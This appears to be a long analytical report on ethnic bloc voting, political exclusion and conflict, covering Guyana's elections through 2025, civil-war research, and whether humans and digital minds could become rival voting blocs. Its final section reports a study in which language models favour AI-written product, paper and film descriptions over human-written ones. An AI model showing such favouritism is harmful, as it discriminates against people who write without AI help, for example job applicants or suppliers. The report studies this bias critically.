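The PNC's long rule is a poor example of a census election, in which an honest count keeps a minority out of power. After 1968, the party of Guyana's second-largest group stayed in power because it controlled the count. Horowitz's minority rule is also different, because it excludes voters without fraud. The voters excluded in Guyana needed only to have their own votes counted, without winning over the PNC's supporters.

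### The PPP in power and the Alliance for Change

The prediction of a permanent minority had a fairer test after 1992, when it was Afro-Guyanese voters who seemed unable to win. The PPP, which now ran as the PPP/Civic, won the next three elections as well. After the 1997 vote, PNC supporters protested for weeks, and Caribbean mediators persuaded the PPP to cut its term by two years. The results since 2001 show how the pattern changed:

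| Election | PPP/C | PNC-led list | Largest other party |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 53.0% | 41.8% | – |
| 2006 | 54.7% | 34.1% | Alliance for Change, 8.4% |
| 2011 | 48.6% | 40.8% | Alliance for Change, 10.3% |
| 2015 | 49.2% | 50.3% (with the Alliance for Change) | – |
| 2020 | 50.7% | 47.3% (with the Alliance for Change) | – |
| 2025 | 55.3% | 17.8% | We Invest in Nationhood, 24.9% |

Three members of parliament who had left different parties founded the Alliance for Change (AFC) in 2005. Raphael Trotman came from the PNC, Khemraj Ramjattan from the PPP, and Sheila Holder from the smaller Working People's Alliance. They wanted support from every group. In 2011, Moses Nagamootoo, a veteran PPP politician, joined them, and the AFC won seven seats. The PPP lost its parliamentary majority but kept the presidency, which goes to the candidate of the list with the most votes, even without a majority.

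The AFC and A Partnership for National Unity (APNU), an alliance led by the PNC, ran a single list in 2015. They won by 4,545 votes, and David Granger became president, although their combined share of the vote was slightly lower than in 2011. The opposition took power by uniting its votes rather than by winning new ones, but this was possible only because the PPP had lost six percentage points between 2006 and 2011.

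In December 2018, Charrandass Persaud, an AFC member, voted with the PPP to bring down his own government by 33 votes to 32. The March 2020 election that followed revived old fears. The returning officer for Region Four, which includes Georgetown, announced about 136,000 votes for the governing coalition, enough to keep it in office. A recount observed by a Caribbean team found 116,941. Granger's coalition disputed the recount, and the PPP's candidate, Irfaan Ali, did not become president until five months after the election. Both sides were fighting for control of the new income from oil, which Guyana had begun to produce in December 2019.

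### We Invest in Nationhood

The election of 1 September 2025 broke up the contest between the two old parties. Azruddin Mohamed, a wealthy Indo-Guyanese gold trader under American sanctions, had founded We Invest in Nationhood (WIN) only three months earlier. Chabrol's *CONFIRMED* (2025) reports certified totals of 242,497 votes and 36 of the 65 seats for the PPP/C, 109,075 votes and 16 seats for WIN, and 77,988 votes and 12 seats for APNU. The AFC, running alone again, won no seats. The EU Election Observation Mission's *Final Report* describes the elections as "peaceful and well-run".

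WIN came first in two of the ten regions, according to IntelliNews' *Guyana's ruling party declares victory in general election*. The state-owned Guyana Chronicle's *President Ali re-elected to office* lists the PPP first in the other eight, so APNU led in none. One of WIN's two regions was Region Ten, a mainly Afro-Guyanese area and a traditional PNC stronghold. It includes Wismar, where crowds drove out the Indo-Guyanese in 1964.

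APNU did better in Region Four. The Department of Public Information's *GECOM declared results for Region Four; 87,536 votes for PPP/C* (2025) gives APNU 46,956 votes there and WIN 41,607. In the same release, the department celebrates the PPP's first comfortable lead in the region, but that lead depended on a divided opposition, since the PPP's 48 percent of the regional vote was slightly less than the combined share of WIN and APNU.

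Guyana Times' *Elections 2025* (2025) concludes that WIN picked up the votes APNU lost. The totals only partly support this. In Region Four, APNU and the AFC together received about 68,000 fewer votes than in 2020. Even if every WIN voter there had previously supported them, more than 26,000 of those lost votes would have gone to other parties or not been cast. WIN also appealed to voters outside the PNC's usual base. In Region One, where most people are Amerindian, Department of Public Information's *PPP/C leads in District One as GECOM announces declared results* (2025) reports 5,716 votes for WIN and 469 for APNU.

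Many former opposition voters may have stayed at home. Kaieteur News (2025) calculated that 253,837 registered voters did not vote in four large regions that the PPP and APNU usually dominate. That figure exaggerates the loss of interest, because the voter list includes many people who live abroad and had grown by almost 15 percent since 2020. Nationally, about 22,000 fewer people voted than in 2020, a fall of about 5 percent.

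### Population change or votes across group lines

The Indo-Guyanese share of the population fell from 43.5 percent in the 2002 census to 39.8 percent in 2012, while the Afro-Guyanese share stayed close to 30 percent. By 2012, people of mixed ancestry made up another 20 percent and Amerindians 10.5 percent. These changes explain why neither of the old blocs can now win a majority alone, but they don't explain the election results well. The Indo-Guyanese share fell by less than 0.4 points a year, much too slowly to account for the six points the PPP lost between 2006 and 2011. After 2011, the party's share of the vote rose at every election, although a smaller Indo-Guyanese population should have reduced it.

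Votes across group lines explain more. If Indo-Guyanese cast 40 percent of the votes in 2025 and all chose the PPP, the party would still have needed about a quarter of everyone else's votes to reach 55 percent. If higher turnout raised their share of voters to 45 percent, it would have needed nearly a fifth. Some Indo-Guyanese certainly voted for other parties, so the PPP's real share of everyone else's votes was probably higher. Many of these votes may have come from Amerindians and people of mixed ancestry, so they don't show that large numbers of Afro-Guyanese now support the PPP.

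Cross-group support made the PPP's majority possible, but most of the increase in its vote share in 2025 came from a smaller opposition vote. The PPP won only about 9,000 more votes than in 2020, while WIN and APNU together won about 31,000 fewer than APNU and the AFC had. If the PPP had won only as many votes as in 2020 and the other parties' totals had been what they were in 2025, its share would still have risen from 50.7 to about 54 percent.

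WIN's success is stronger evidence that the old blocs have weakened. WIN has an Indo-Guyanese leader, yet it came first in Region Ten, where most voters are Afro-Guyanese. To do so, it had to draw voters away from the party most associated with their group. Many of them may still have been voting against the PPP, as they had before, but *apan jaat* can't explain why they no longer needed an Afro-Guyanese leader to do it.

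The new party may not last. The AFC held seven seats before it allied with the PNC, and by 2025 it had less than 1 percent of the vote. Mohamed became leader of the opposition in January 2026, with APNU's 12 members abstaining (News Americas, *Azruddin Mohamed Now Officially Guyana's New Opposition Leader After Months Of Silence*, 2026). In October he ruled out a coalition with either of the old parties (Cato, *Opposition Leader Pours Cold Water On Political Alliances With PNC/R Or PPP/C*, 2026).

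Four days later, a magistrate ordered Mohamed held in custody on a charge of sharing surveillance footage without permission, which his lawyers dispute. He also faces an American extradition request over alleged fraud and money laundering. According to The Rio Times' *Guyana Rally Demands Opposition Chief Freed* (2026), he was still in prison when parliament met on 11 November. Kaieteur News' *GTUC demands release of opposition leader to attend parliament* (2026) reports that those who had demanded he be allowed to take part included the Guyana Trades Union Congress, which also led the 1963 strike against Jagan.

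## Whether bloc voting or exclusion from power leads to violence

In Sri Lanka, Northern Ireland and Guyana, people voted by ethnic group, at least one large group had little or no share in government, and political violence followed. These three cases are not enough to show that bloc voting leads to exclusion and exclusion leads to violence. The countries are well known partly because of the violence, so we can't tell from them how often similar politics stays peaceful.

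### The selection problem

Suppose ethnic groups vote as blocs in 50 countries and don't in another 50, and five countries in each set have a civil war. The risk is 10 percent either way, so bloc voting makes no difference. But a researcher who studied only the five countries with both bloc voting and a war would find that bloc voting came before every war, and could probably give a plausible explanation of how it caused them. To discover the mistake, the researcher would also have to look at the 45 bloc-voting countries that stayed peaceful and the 50 countries without bloc voting.

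Horowitz's list of 78 countries includes only those with a serious ethnic conflict, so it can show how such countries governed themselves but not what made them violent.

A large dataset can have a similar problem. Many studies of ethnic rebellion used Minorities at Risk, a dataset that mainly covers minorities already mobilised in politics. *Why Do Ethnic Groups Rebel?* (Cederman, Wimmer and Min 2010) points out that it largely leaves out groups in power, so researchers could compare badly treated groups with groups treated somewhat better, but not with groups that helped run the government. This may be why their results conflicted. Some found that political discrimination made rebellion more likely, while a study of the 1980s suggested the opposite.

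### Ethnic diversity and civil war

*Ethnicity, Insurgency, and Civil War* (Fearon and Laitin, 2003) included peaceful countries from the start, covering 161 countries between 1945 and 1999. It counted a conflict as a civil war if a state and an organised group fought each other and the fighting killed at least 1,000 people in total, at least 100 a year on average, and at least 100 on each side. By this definition, 127 civil wars began in 6,610 country-years, or about two for every hundred years that a country was in the data. The Troubles in Northern Ireland only just reach the required yearly average, and the violence in Guyana in the early 1960s falls well short of 1,000 deaths.

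Fearon and Laitin mainly measured diversity by the chance that two randomly chosen people in a country belong to different ethnolinguistic groups. They found that more diverse countries had more civil wars, but that the difference disappeared once they controlled for income. An otherwise typical country at the tenth percentile of income had an 18 percent chance of a civil war starting within a decade, compared with 11 percent at the median and 1 percent at the ninetieth percentile.

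They also tested a prediction they took from Horowitz, that the worst conflicts occur where an ethnic majority can be sure of winning every election against a sizeable minority. They identified 74 countries whose largest group had more than 49 percent of the population and whose second-largest had more than 7 percent. These countries were no more likely than others to have a civil war.

Fearon and Laitin argue that ethnic grievances are too common to predict something as rare as civil war. A few hundred or a few thousand guerrillas can keep a war going if they have somewhere to hide and the government is too weak to find them. Poverty makes this more likely because poor states tend to have weak police and armies. Mountains also help rebels hide.

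However, the test of Horowitz's prediction relies on population figures and doesn't measure how people vote. Some of the 74 countries may have had little ethnic voting, and in others the minority may have had a share in government. Controlling for income could also hide part of the effect if ethnic divisions make a country poorer, a possibility that Fearon and Laitin acknowledge. Their definition of civil war also excludes massacres without organised resistance, so a pogrom like the one in Sri Lanka in 1983 would not by itself count.

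In *Ethnicity and Conflict*, Esteban, Mayoral and Ray (2012) started from a theory of conflict intensity and found that both ethnic fractionalization and polarization were significantly related to conflict. Their results don't directly contradict Fearon and Laitin's, since the conditions that start a war may differ from those that make it worse, but they are a reason to keep the question of diversity open.

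### Groups outside the government

Cederman and colleagues asked about power instead of diversity. With the help of nearly 100 experts, they built the Ethnic Power Relations dataset, which lists politically relevant ethnic groups from 1946 to 2005 and records each group's access to executive power every year. They counted a group as politically relevant if an organisation claimed to represent it in national politics or if the state discriminated against it. They then recorded when someone began an armed conflict against the government in the group's name, using a threshold of only 25 battle deaths in a year:

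| Group's position | Group-years | New conflicts | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior partner in government | 2,884 | 9 | 0.31% |
| Junior partner in government | 5,357 | 18 | 0.34% |
| Regional autonomy only | 5,433 | 13 | 0.24% |
| Powerless | 7,482 | 45 | 0.60% |
| Discriminated against | 4,506 | 42 | 0.93% |
| Self-declared separatist rule | 476 | 19 | 3.99% |

Overall, conflicts began in 0.66 percent of group-years for excluded groups and 0.23 percent for groups in power. But the second figure includes groups that ruled alone or almost alone, which by definition couldn't rebel against the government. Without them, the rate for groups in power is 0.33 percent, so excluded groups rebelled about twice as often.

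The difference grew when Cederman and colleagues left out those ruling groups and adjusted for group size, earlier conflicts, national income and population. In this main estimate, excluded groups were about three times as likely to begin a conflict as groups with a share in government. They found a similar difference when comparing groups within the same country, although that test could use only countries that had had a conflict. Democracies were no less likely than autocracies to have ethnic conflicts, so the right to vote didn't noticeably reduce the risk.

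Groups that had recently lost power were even more likely to rebel than groups that simply lacked it. A group whose position had worsened in the previous two years was about five times as likely to rebel as a group in government. This matters for permanent minorities, because a group that has never governed has no recent loss to reverse. Among excluded groups, larger ones were more likely to rebel.

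Rebellion was rare even among excluded groups. If their yearly risk stayed at 0.66 percent, about four in five would go 30 years without a conflict. At the 0.33 percent rate for groups that shared power, about nine in ten would.

The study records who held office but not how people voted, so it includes both groups excluded by dictators and groups outvoted in fair elections. It leaves out riots and one-sided massacres. It also covers only states with at least a million people and 5,000 square kilometres of land, which rules out Guyana and Mauritius.

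These findings are compatible with Fearon and Laitin's. In a companion study that compared whole countries, Wimmer, Cederman and Min also found that highly diverse societies were not more prone to conflict. Rebellion was more likely where the state excluded a large part of the population because of its ethnicity. Rival elites were more likely to fight one another where many of them shared power.

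### Whether sharing power causes peace

Comparing how often included and excluded groups rebel can mislead, because governments choose which groups to share power with. If they exclude the groups they trust least, those groups may rebel more often for reasons that have little to do with exclusion, and the comparison will exaggerate the benefit of sharing power. If they instead bring in the groups most likely to rebel, the comparison will make power-sharing look less useful than it is.

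Cederman, Hug and Wucherpfennig (2022), in *Sharing Power, Securing Peace?*, addressed this by studying former colonies. Differences in how European empires ruled affected which ethnic groups were in government at independence. The researchers used these differences to predict each group's place in government, then tested whether this predicted place was related to later wars. Groups that shared power were less likely to become involved in an ethnic civil war.

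They studied groups around the world with a statistical model of a government deciding whether to share power with a possible rebel. They found that governments tended to share power where they expected trouble, so simple comparisons understated how much sharing power helped. Wucherpfennig's *Executive Power Sharing in the Face of Civil War* also takes this modeling approach.

The colonial evidence assumes that an empire's way of ruling affected later wars only by determining who was in government at independence. That is a strong assumption, because colonial rulers also decided who went to school and who joined the army, and either could affect whether a group later rebelled. Even so, the evidence makes it harder to argue that exclusion is linked to rebellion only because governments exclude groups that would have rebelled anyway.

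Power-sharing rules seem to matter mainly when leaders follow them. Bormann, Cederman and colleagues (2019), in *Power Sharing*, compared the effects of formal institutions and actual government behavior, and found that the institutions reduced ethnic conflict mostly by leading groups to share power in practice. A promise like the 1957 pact in Sri Lanka, which the prime minister abandoned within a year, would therefore do little to prevent violence.

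### Whether counting groups causes conflict

If exclusion makes rebellion more likely, a government might hope to avoid it by not recording who belongs to which group. In *Census Enumeration and Group Conflict*, Lieberman and Singh (2017) checked whether national censuses since 1800 asked about race, tribe, religion, language, caste or indigenous status. They then compared ethnic conflict, measured in several ways, between countries that counted people by these categories and countries that didn't.

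Between 1946 and 2005, countries that counted ethnic groups had nearly three times the odds of a new ethnic war in a given year as countries that didn't, after allowing for income, population and time since independence. The odds remained about two to three times as high when Lieberman and Singh also allowed for seven measures of diversity and political exclusion, one at a time.

A census could contribute to conflict because people learn from it which categories matter and how large each group is, and this is especially likely where a group's size affects who gets power. *Consociationalism and the politics of the census*, a comparison of Bosnia and Northern Ireland, finds support for the idea that people come into conflict over the census where power-sharing rules reserve positions for named groups. Myanmar's government held the country's first census in over 30 years in April 2014, during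 peace talks with ethnic armed groups. The report *Counting the costs* argues that the census worsened ethnic and religious tensions because its organisers took too little account of the political risks.

But the conflicts in Myanmar began long before the census, which illustrates why correlation may not show causation. Lieberman and Singh call this a "chicken-and-egg" problem. A state may count ethnic groups because they are already political rivals, in which case the rivalry explains both the census and the war. A state may also stop counting because it fears conflict. Lebanon hasn't held a full census since 1932 because new figures could upset the division of power among its religious communities. Such decisions would make counting look safer than it is, because some of the most divided countries would be among those that don't count.

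Some of the evidence also depends on which countries are included. If counting ethnic groups creates political divisions, a country should have more politically relevant groups after it starts counting them. Lieberman and Singh found this increase when they followed countries over time, but it disappeared when they included Russia and China. They left both out of their main analysis because the two have far more ethnic groups than any other country.

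They also found that counting both language and religion in a census was significantly linked to ethnic war only where the two divisions largely coincided, as they do between Sinhalese Buddhists and Tamil Hindus in Sri Lanka. Where speakers of one language belonged to several religions, the link was too weak to distinguish from chance. A census may therefore sharpen existing divisions more than it creates new ones. Refusing to hold a census would also have a limited effect where nearly everyone votes by ethnic group, because every election would still give people a rough count of each group.

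### Bloc voting without civil war

Mauritius, Trinidad and Tobago, and South Africa have all had strong group voting but no ethnic civil war since their first elections as independent or fully democratic states. Choosing countries because they stayed peaceful introduces its own selection bias, but these cases can show which supposed causes of violence are not enough to produce it.

About half of Mauritians are Hindus and a sixth are Muslims, both mostly of Indian descent. Most of the others are Creoles, many of them descended from slaves whom Europeans brought from Africa. In the 1967 election, Hindus mainly supported independence and most Creoles opposed it. Riots between Creoles and Muslims killed more than 20 people shortly before independence in 1968. The country has had few deadly riots since, although several people died in riots in 1999 after a popular Creole singer was found dead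 in a police cell.

Hindus in Mauritius could have formed a permanent governing bloc, but they have usually divided their votes between rival parties, which need allies from other communities. In 1982, 1995 and 2024, an opposition alliance won all 60 seats on the main island, which could not happen if people always voted by community. The electoral system also gives up to eight extra seats to losing candidates, mainly to help underrepresented communities. Officials still allocate these seats using the 1972 census, the last to record people's communities. Other communities have shared in government, but nearly every prime minister has been Hindu.

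Trinidad and Tobago is the closest comparison to Guyana. Its two largest groups also descend from enslaved Africans and Indian labourers, and each now makes up a little over a third of the population. The People's National Movement, which most Afro-Trinidadians supported, governed from 1956 to 1986. People of Indian descent had little national power in that time but did not rebel. Basdeo Panday became the first prime minister of Indian descent in 1995, and the two main parties have taken turns in government since then. When they won 18 seats each in 2001, the president's choice of prime minister caused a bitter dispute, but the parties settled it with another election.

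The country has had political violence. Part of the army mutinied in 1970 during Black Power protests, and about two dozen people died in 1990 when an armed Muslim group tried to overthrow the government. Neither conflict was between the two main ethnic groups.

In South Africa, where most black voters and most white voters supported different parties, white voters became a permanent minority in 1994. A few white extremists planned or carried out attacks, but there was no large-scale rebellion. Political violence killed roughly 14,000 people in the four years before the 1994 election, most of them in fighting that involved supporters of the ANC and Inkatha, both mainly black organisations. The killing declined after the election, though it continued for some time in KwaZulu-Natal. More than 350 people died in riots in 2021 after a court jailed former president Jacob Zuma.

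### What the peaceful countries had in common

A share in government probably helped keep the peace in South Africa. Until 1999, any party with at least 5 percent of the seats could claim places in the cabinet. The National Party, which had created apartheid, joined the first government and left in 1996, while Inkatha stayed until 2004. Communities in Mauritius have also shared power through party alliances. But Trinidad remained peaceful for three decades while one of its largest groups had little share in government.

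Courts can reassure a group that can't win an election. South Africa's Constitutional Court refused to approve the first draft of the permanent constitution in 1996, although the ANC had nearly two-thirds of the seats in parliament. Mauritius and Trinidad kept the Privy Council in London as their highest court. But that court also heard appeals from Ceylon and upheld the laws that took citizenship and the vote from most Indian Tamils there. An independent court may give little protection if the laws it has to apply are weak.

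Economic security may have mattered more. White South Africans kept most of their property and remained much richer than black South Africans on average. Oil income helped Trinidad's governments pay for jobs and services, and Mauritius combined rapid growth with free schooling, health care and pensions. This fits Fearon and Laitin's finding about income, but Northern Ireland was richer than any of these countries when the Troubles began.

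In Mauritius, divisions within the largest group gave minorities regular chances to join a government. In South Africa, the ANC didn't need other parties' votes until 2024, when it formed a coalition that included the DA, whose supporters are mainly white. Trinidad has no majority group, and about a fifth of its people are of mixed ancestry, so neither main party could count on winning every future election.

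Potential rebels in these countries also had fewer military opportunities. White South Africans were spread across the country, and the main groups in Mauritius and Trinidad live on small islands with no friendly state next door. By contrast, the Tamil Tigers had a region they could claim as a homeland and, for a time, support from India, and the IRA could cross the border into the Republic of Ireland. Cederman and colleagues list concentrated settlement and foreign support among the known causes of civil war, but didn't have the data to include them.

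### The link with the strongest evidence

The evidence is strongest for the link between exclusion and rebellion. It comes from comparing excluded groups with groups in government, including those that never fought, and the risk was highest where exclusion was most severe. Evidence from former colonies also suggests that sharing power helps cause peace. Exclusion raises the risk of rebellion, but most excluded groups never rebel.

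Whether bloc voting excludes a group from power depends mostly on the groups' relative sizes, and it does not have to lead to exclusion. In Mauritius and Kerala, communities kept distinct political loyalties and still shared office.

There is much weaker evidence that bloc voting causes violence even when every group has a share in power. The closest test is Fearon and Laitin's, which found no added risk in countries with an ethnic majority and a large minority, but it didn't measure votes. A better test would combine the Ethnic Power Relations data with a measure of how distinctively each group votes, such as the one Houle and colleagues calculated. It could then compare bloc-voting groups that are shut out of power with those that share it.

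## Whether the line between humans and digital minds resembles an ethnic one

The line between humans and digital minds has several of the features that turned inherited traits into voting blocs, and some of them would be stronger than in any ethnic division. However, digital minds may have much less in common with one another than members of an ethnic group do.

### Comparing the two lines

A digital mind can't acquire human ancestors, so its origin would be as permanent as a person's descent. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, argue that a mind could survive a move from one computer to another, but it would still be digital. Only humans might be able to cross the line, by uploading their minds to computers.

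It would be easy to tell a robot from a human at a polling station, but much harder in an online conversation. In the interview *Jeff Sebo on digital minds*, the philosopher says that many AI systems may not communicate with people at all, and that people may fail to recognise the most unfamiliar ones as minds. But if the law set different rules for the two groups, officials would have to record which voters were digital. Politicians would also find it hard to hide whether they were human or digital, and the voters Chandra describes need to know little else about them.

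Members of an ethnic group usually believe they share ancestors. Digital minds would come from rival companies and have different designs, and a system that runs a power station might share no history with one that writes songs. But copies of a single system would be closer than siblings. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that such copies could share rights and responsibilities, for instance over a joint reputation. If digital minds felt anything like ethnic loyalty, they might feel it towards their own copies rather than towards digital minds in general.

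Marriage and children would do little to connect humans and digital minds. A human might treat a digital companion as a spouse, but most digital minds would probably not belong to a human household. Separate voting blocs could form as a result, but they would not be inevitable, since Chewas and Tumbukas in Zambia voted together even though they seldom married each other.

The two groups would also live under different conditions. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, point out that a digital mind would need computer hardware but not food or housing, and that pollution, disease and biological ageing wouldn't harm it. A government could therefore help mainly one group by funding hospitals or data centres. Their interests would still overlap, because humans would use services that digital minds provided and a power cut would hurt both groups.

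Digital minds might depend on the state even more than voters in a patronage-democracy do. Bostrom and Shulman warn that someone could create, imprison, copy or kill a digital mind inside a private computer without anyone else knowing. They suggest that digital minds may need something like the services that protect children from abuse. If officials could decide case by case whom to protect, digital minds would have a strong reason to want their own representatives in government. That reason would be weaker if independent inspectors enforced fixed rules.

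Grievances could build up before digital minds had any political rights. Sebo thinks that unless attitudes change, people will probably use AI systems on a large scale in ways that would be exploitation if the systems were sentient. Humans who had lost jobs to digital workers might also have grievances. But ethnic grievances last partly because parents pass them on to their children, whereas a new digital mind might start with detailed memories of how people had treated earlier versions, or know nothing about it.

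Finally, somebody has to gain by turning the division into a political cause. A human politician could promise to protect humans from digital competition even if no digital mind could vote. A party for digital minds would need enough digital voters to influence who governed. Chewas had the numbers to do this in Malawi but not in Zambia.

The table summarises the comparison. In the last column, "sourced" means that a published work describes digital minds this way. In every row, the effect on voting is an inference from human cases.

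| Condition | The human/digital line | Likely effect on bloc voting | Basis of the description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed membership | Digital origin is permanent, but humans might upload | Strengthens it | Inferred |
| Visibility | Clear in official records, often unclear in daily life | Mixed | Daily life sourced (*Jeff Sebo on digital minds*), records inferred |
| Shared origin | Common among copies, absent among digital minds in general | Weakens it | Inferred |
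| Family ties | Few shared households | Strengthens it | Inferred |
| Living conditions | Different physical needs | Strengthens it | Sourced (Shulman and Bostrom) |
| Dependence on the state | Digital minds need protection inside private computers | Strengthens it | Sourced (Bostrom and Shulman) |
| Past grievance | Exploitation is likely, memory of it uncertain | Mixed | Exploitation sourced (*Jeff Sebo on digital minds*), memory inferred |
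| Leaders who gain | Likely among humans, dependent on numbers among digital minds | Mixed | Inferred |

### Issues that could split the electorate in two

These conditions would matter most if important political issues also divided humans from digital minds. Energy is the clearest candidate. Shulman and Bostrom give a hypothetical case in which the energy needed to support one human for a month could support ten digital minds for a year, so the same energy would sustain 120 times as many digital minds as humans. They think a difference of this kind would be a powerful argument for giving scarce energy to digital minds. Humans would be unlikely to vote for that. In a severe shortage, both groups might believe that their survival depended on the outcome of an election.

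Welfare payments raise the same problem. If a government paid every human and digital mind an equal basic income, a rapidly growing digital population could exhaust the budget. Shulman and Bostrom argue that the payment would have to fall below what a human needs to live, although it might still be enough for a digital mind. Paying humans a higher rate would avoid this, but digital minds could reasonably object that the state was treating them as second-class citizens.

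Ownership would divide humans from digital minds less neatly, because humans would have material reasons to vote on both sides. A digital mind that belonged to a company would gain from a law that let it own itself and keep its earnings. The company's shareholders would lose, and so might customers who had relied on the digital mind's cheap work. But a human who competed with it for a job might support the same law, because a digital worker that demanded wages would be a weaker competitor.

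The legal status of digital minds is the issue that most resembles an ethnic one. A referendum on whether they should keep the vote could divide the electorate as neatly as the question of an official language did in Ceylon. Digital minds with opposite views on taxes and war would all stand to lose the same right. Humans might fear that a digital majority would later take away their own rights. If each side expected a single defeat to be permanent, both would have the same motive as Guyana's parties to secure the rules before the other side could change them.

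### How much digital minds could differ

Digital minds' variety is the main reason to doubt that they would stay united. Shulman and Bostrom write that some digital minds would differ from one another more than a human mind differs from a cat's. Some might think thousands of times faster than a human. A designer could give a digital mind ordinary human desires, or a single wish that is trivially easy to satisfy, such as for at least fourteen stars to exist.

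Such differences would give digital minds different political interests. Minds that run very fast need more hardware, so they might want the government to build data centres quickly, while slower ones might prefer cheap electricity. A digital mind that wanted to live indefinitely would care about laws on deletion. Some experts surveyed for *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) thought that other digital minds might not mind being switched off, or might have no interest in politics. A party for digital minds would struggle to write a programme that appealed to all of them.

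Even a varied group can vote as a bloc, though. Most Scheduled Caste voters in Uttar Pradesh supported the same party, although their many castes are linked largely by how other people and the state have treated them. Digital minds could be at least as varied and still vote together if the law treated them all alike, particularly if it gave none of them secure rights. Bostrom and Shulman want a principle of non-discrimination mainly to keep digital minds from becoming "an abused subordinate caste". If such a principle succeeded, it would also remove one of the strongest reasons for them to vote as a group.

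Humans would also keep their existing political differences. A religious conservative and a secular socialist might both oppose votes for digital minds but disagree about nearly everything else a government does. They would vote for the same party only if they considered voting rights for digital minds more important than the rest.

Some people would also have close ties with particular digital minds. Shulman and Bostrom note that AI systems could work as administrators, advisers, factory workers and personal assistants, and that people might be closer to them than to human strangers on the other side of the world. A widower might vote to protect the digital companion he talks to every evening. These ties could work like the joking kinship that links ethnic groups in Mali.

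But their effect might be limited. The median estimate among Caviola and Saad's experts was that only 10 percent of digital minds would be designed for social interaction with humans, although about a third expected a majority to be. Affection for one digital mind also needn't extend to others. The widower could want legal protection for his companion and still oppose giving millions of industrial systems the vote.

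### Uploaded humans and hybrids

An uploaded human would belong to both groups. Uploading, or *whole brain emulation*, would mean scanning a person's brain in enough detail for a computer to reproduce how it works. Nobody can do this with a human brain today. Bostrom and Shulman believe that an accurate emulation would be conscious and that the person could survive in it. They also make an exception for emulations when they discuss how different digital minds could be, because an emulation would closely resemble a biological human mind.

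Suppose a retired teacher uploads her mind. She remembers her childhood, speaks the same language and still loves her husband, who remains biological. She has probably kept her party loyalty. But she now needs hardware instead of food, and she could die if someone deleted a file. She may vote as she always has on pensions and schools but side with other digital minds on energy and the protection of data.

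Her case shows that the line between humans and digital minds combines two traits that usually go together, what a mind runs on and how it came into existence. Bostrom and Shulman address each trait with a separate principle of non-discrimination. If two beings have the same functions and conscious experience, one principle rules out a difference in moral status based on physical material, and the other rules out one based on origin.

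Politicians could choose which trait to emphasise, much as Indian politicians switch between caste and religion. An electorate might consist of 45 percent biological humans, 15 percent uploaded humans and 40 percent digital minds that developers created from scratch. Humans would have a 60 percent majority if everyone voted by origin, while digital minds, including the uploaded humans, would have a 55 percent majority if everyone voted by physical form. The uploaded humans would be in the majority either way, so both other groups would have a reason to court them.

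Uploaded humans may not arrive early enough to have this effect. Caviola and Saad's experts thought that brain simulations were the computer systems most likely to be capable of subjective experience in principle, but they expected the first digital minds to be machine learning systems. Voters and parties could have years to get used to a division between humans and machines before uploads complicated it, and the biological majority might then refuse to accept uploads as human. But some experts thought that in the long run, if most humans became digital, the distinction between human rights and digital rights might no longer matter much.

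Hybrids would make the line difficult to draw. A person with a small brain implant is plainly still human. If surgeons could replace her brain cells with electronic parts one at a time, no single operation would obviously make her digital. A law could set a threshold at half the brain, but people just above and just below it might be almost identical.

An arbitrary line can still have serious consequences. Under the Population Registration Act of 1950, South African officials assigned everyone to a racial category, partly by appearance and social acceptance, and some people later changed category on appeal. The state denied most of the population the vote despite these uncertain cases. Hybrids would be more likely to weaken the division if there were many of them and the law left them free to choose their allies, like people of mixed ancestry in Trinidad.

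### Opinion on rights for AI

Human opinion will matter first, because humans would have to decide whether digital minds could vote before any digital mind could take part in the decision. Surveys suggest that humans would disagree with one another. In the Sentience Institute's 2023 survey of American adults, 38 percent supported legal rights for sentient AI, while 69 percent supported a ban on sentient AI. The question about rights wasn't specifically about voting.

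Caviola and Saad asked experts how opinion might develop. In February and March 2025, they surveyed 67 people, including specialists in digital minds, AI researchers, philosophers and professional forecasters. For the questions about public opinion, the experts had to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040, and to describe the world ten years later. Caviola and Saad defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience. About 50 experts answered each of these questions:

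| Ten years after the first digital mind | Median estimate |
|---|---|
| Citizens who believe that digital minds exist | 60% |
| Citizens who want digital minds to have basic protection from harm | 50% |
| Citizens who want them to have civil rights as well | 30% |
| Chance that their rights are among the five most contentious issues in US politics | 37.5% |
| Chance that at least 10,000 digital minds consistently demand civil rights | 70% |

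The experts disagreed widely, especially about US politics. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably included too many people who already thought digital minds were likely or important. The figures are informed guesses about a situation that may never arise, so they should carry less weight than a poll about an existing issue.

If the guesses are roughly right, humans would be divided on digital rights, but humans and digital minds could still vote very differently. If 30 percent of humans and 95 percent of digital minds supported a party that promised civil rights for digital minds, and everyone else supported its only rival, the electoral distance between the groups would be 0.65 on Huber's measure. That is about the same as the distance between Catholics and Protestants in Northern Ireland when researchers asked about political identity. The 95 percent is an assumption, though,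 and few elections are decided by one issue.

The way digital minds get the vote might also prevent a purely digital party from forming. They could get it only if some human party had campaigned for it, and they might then support that party in return, much as Hindus in Bangladesh supported the Awami League. The electorate would be divided, but digital minds would share a party with many humans.

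*The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (2025) warns that the issue is more likely to become politicised over time if political factions already disagree about AI rights. It is unclear which side existing parties would take. One view among Caviola and Saad's experts was that the American left might eventually support digital minds but hesitate at first because it associated them with the technology industry. If the dispute followed existing party lines, it could make party politics more bitter but also keep humans from uniting against digital minds.

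### Language models and AI-written text

There is no direct evidence about how digital minds would vote, but researchers have tested whether current AI systems favour other AI systems. *AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment on five language models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The researchers collected human-written descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, and had the models write their own descriptions of the same items. They then asked each model to choose between an item with a human description and the same item with an AI description, and showed every pair in both orders.

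AI descriptions might simply have been better. To check this, Laurito and colleagues asked 13 human research assistants to make similar choices without knowing who had written what. The table shows how often humans and models chose the item with the AI description:

| Item and author of the AI description | Humans | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Products, GPT-4 | 36% | 89% |
| Papers, GPT-4 | 61% | 78% |
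| Films, GPT-4 | 58% | 70% |
| Products, GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% |
| Papers, GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% |
| Films, GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% |

The models chose AI-written descriptions more often than humans did in five of the six comparisons, and the difference was largest for products. Only six human assistants judged each type of item, so the human figures are rough. Laurito and colleagues conclude that AI assistants could discriminate against people who write without AI help. This could do harm if companies used such assistants to choose suppliers or job applicants.

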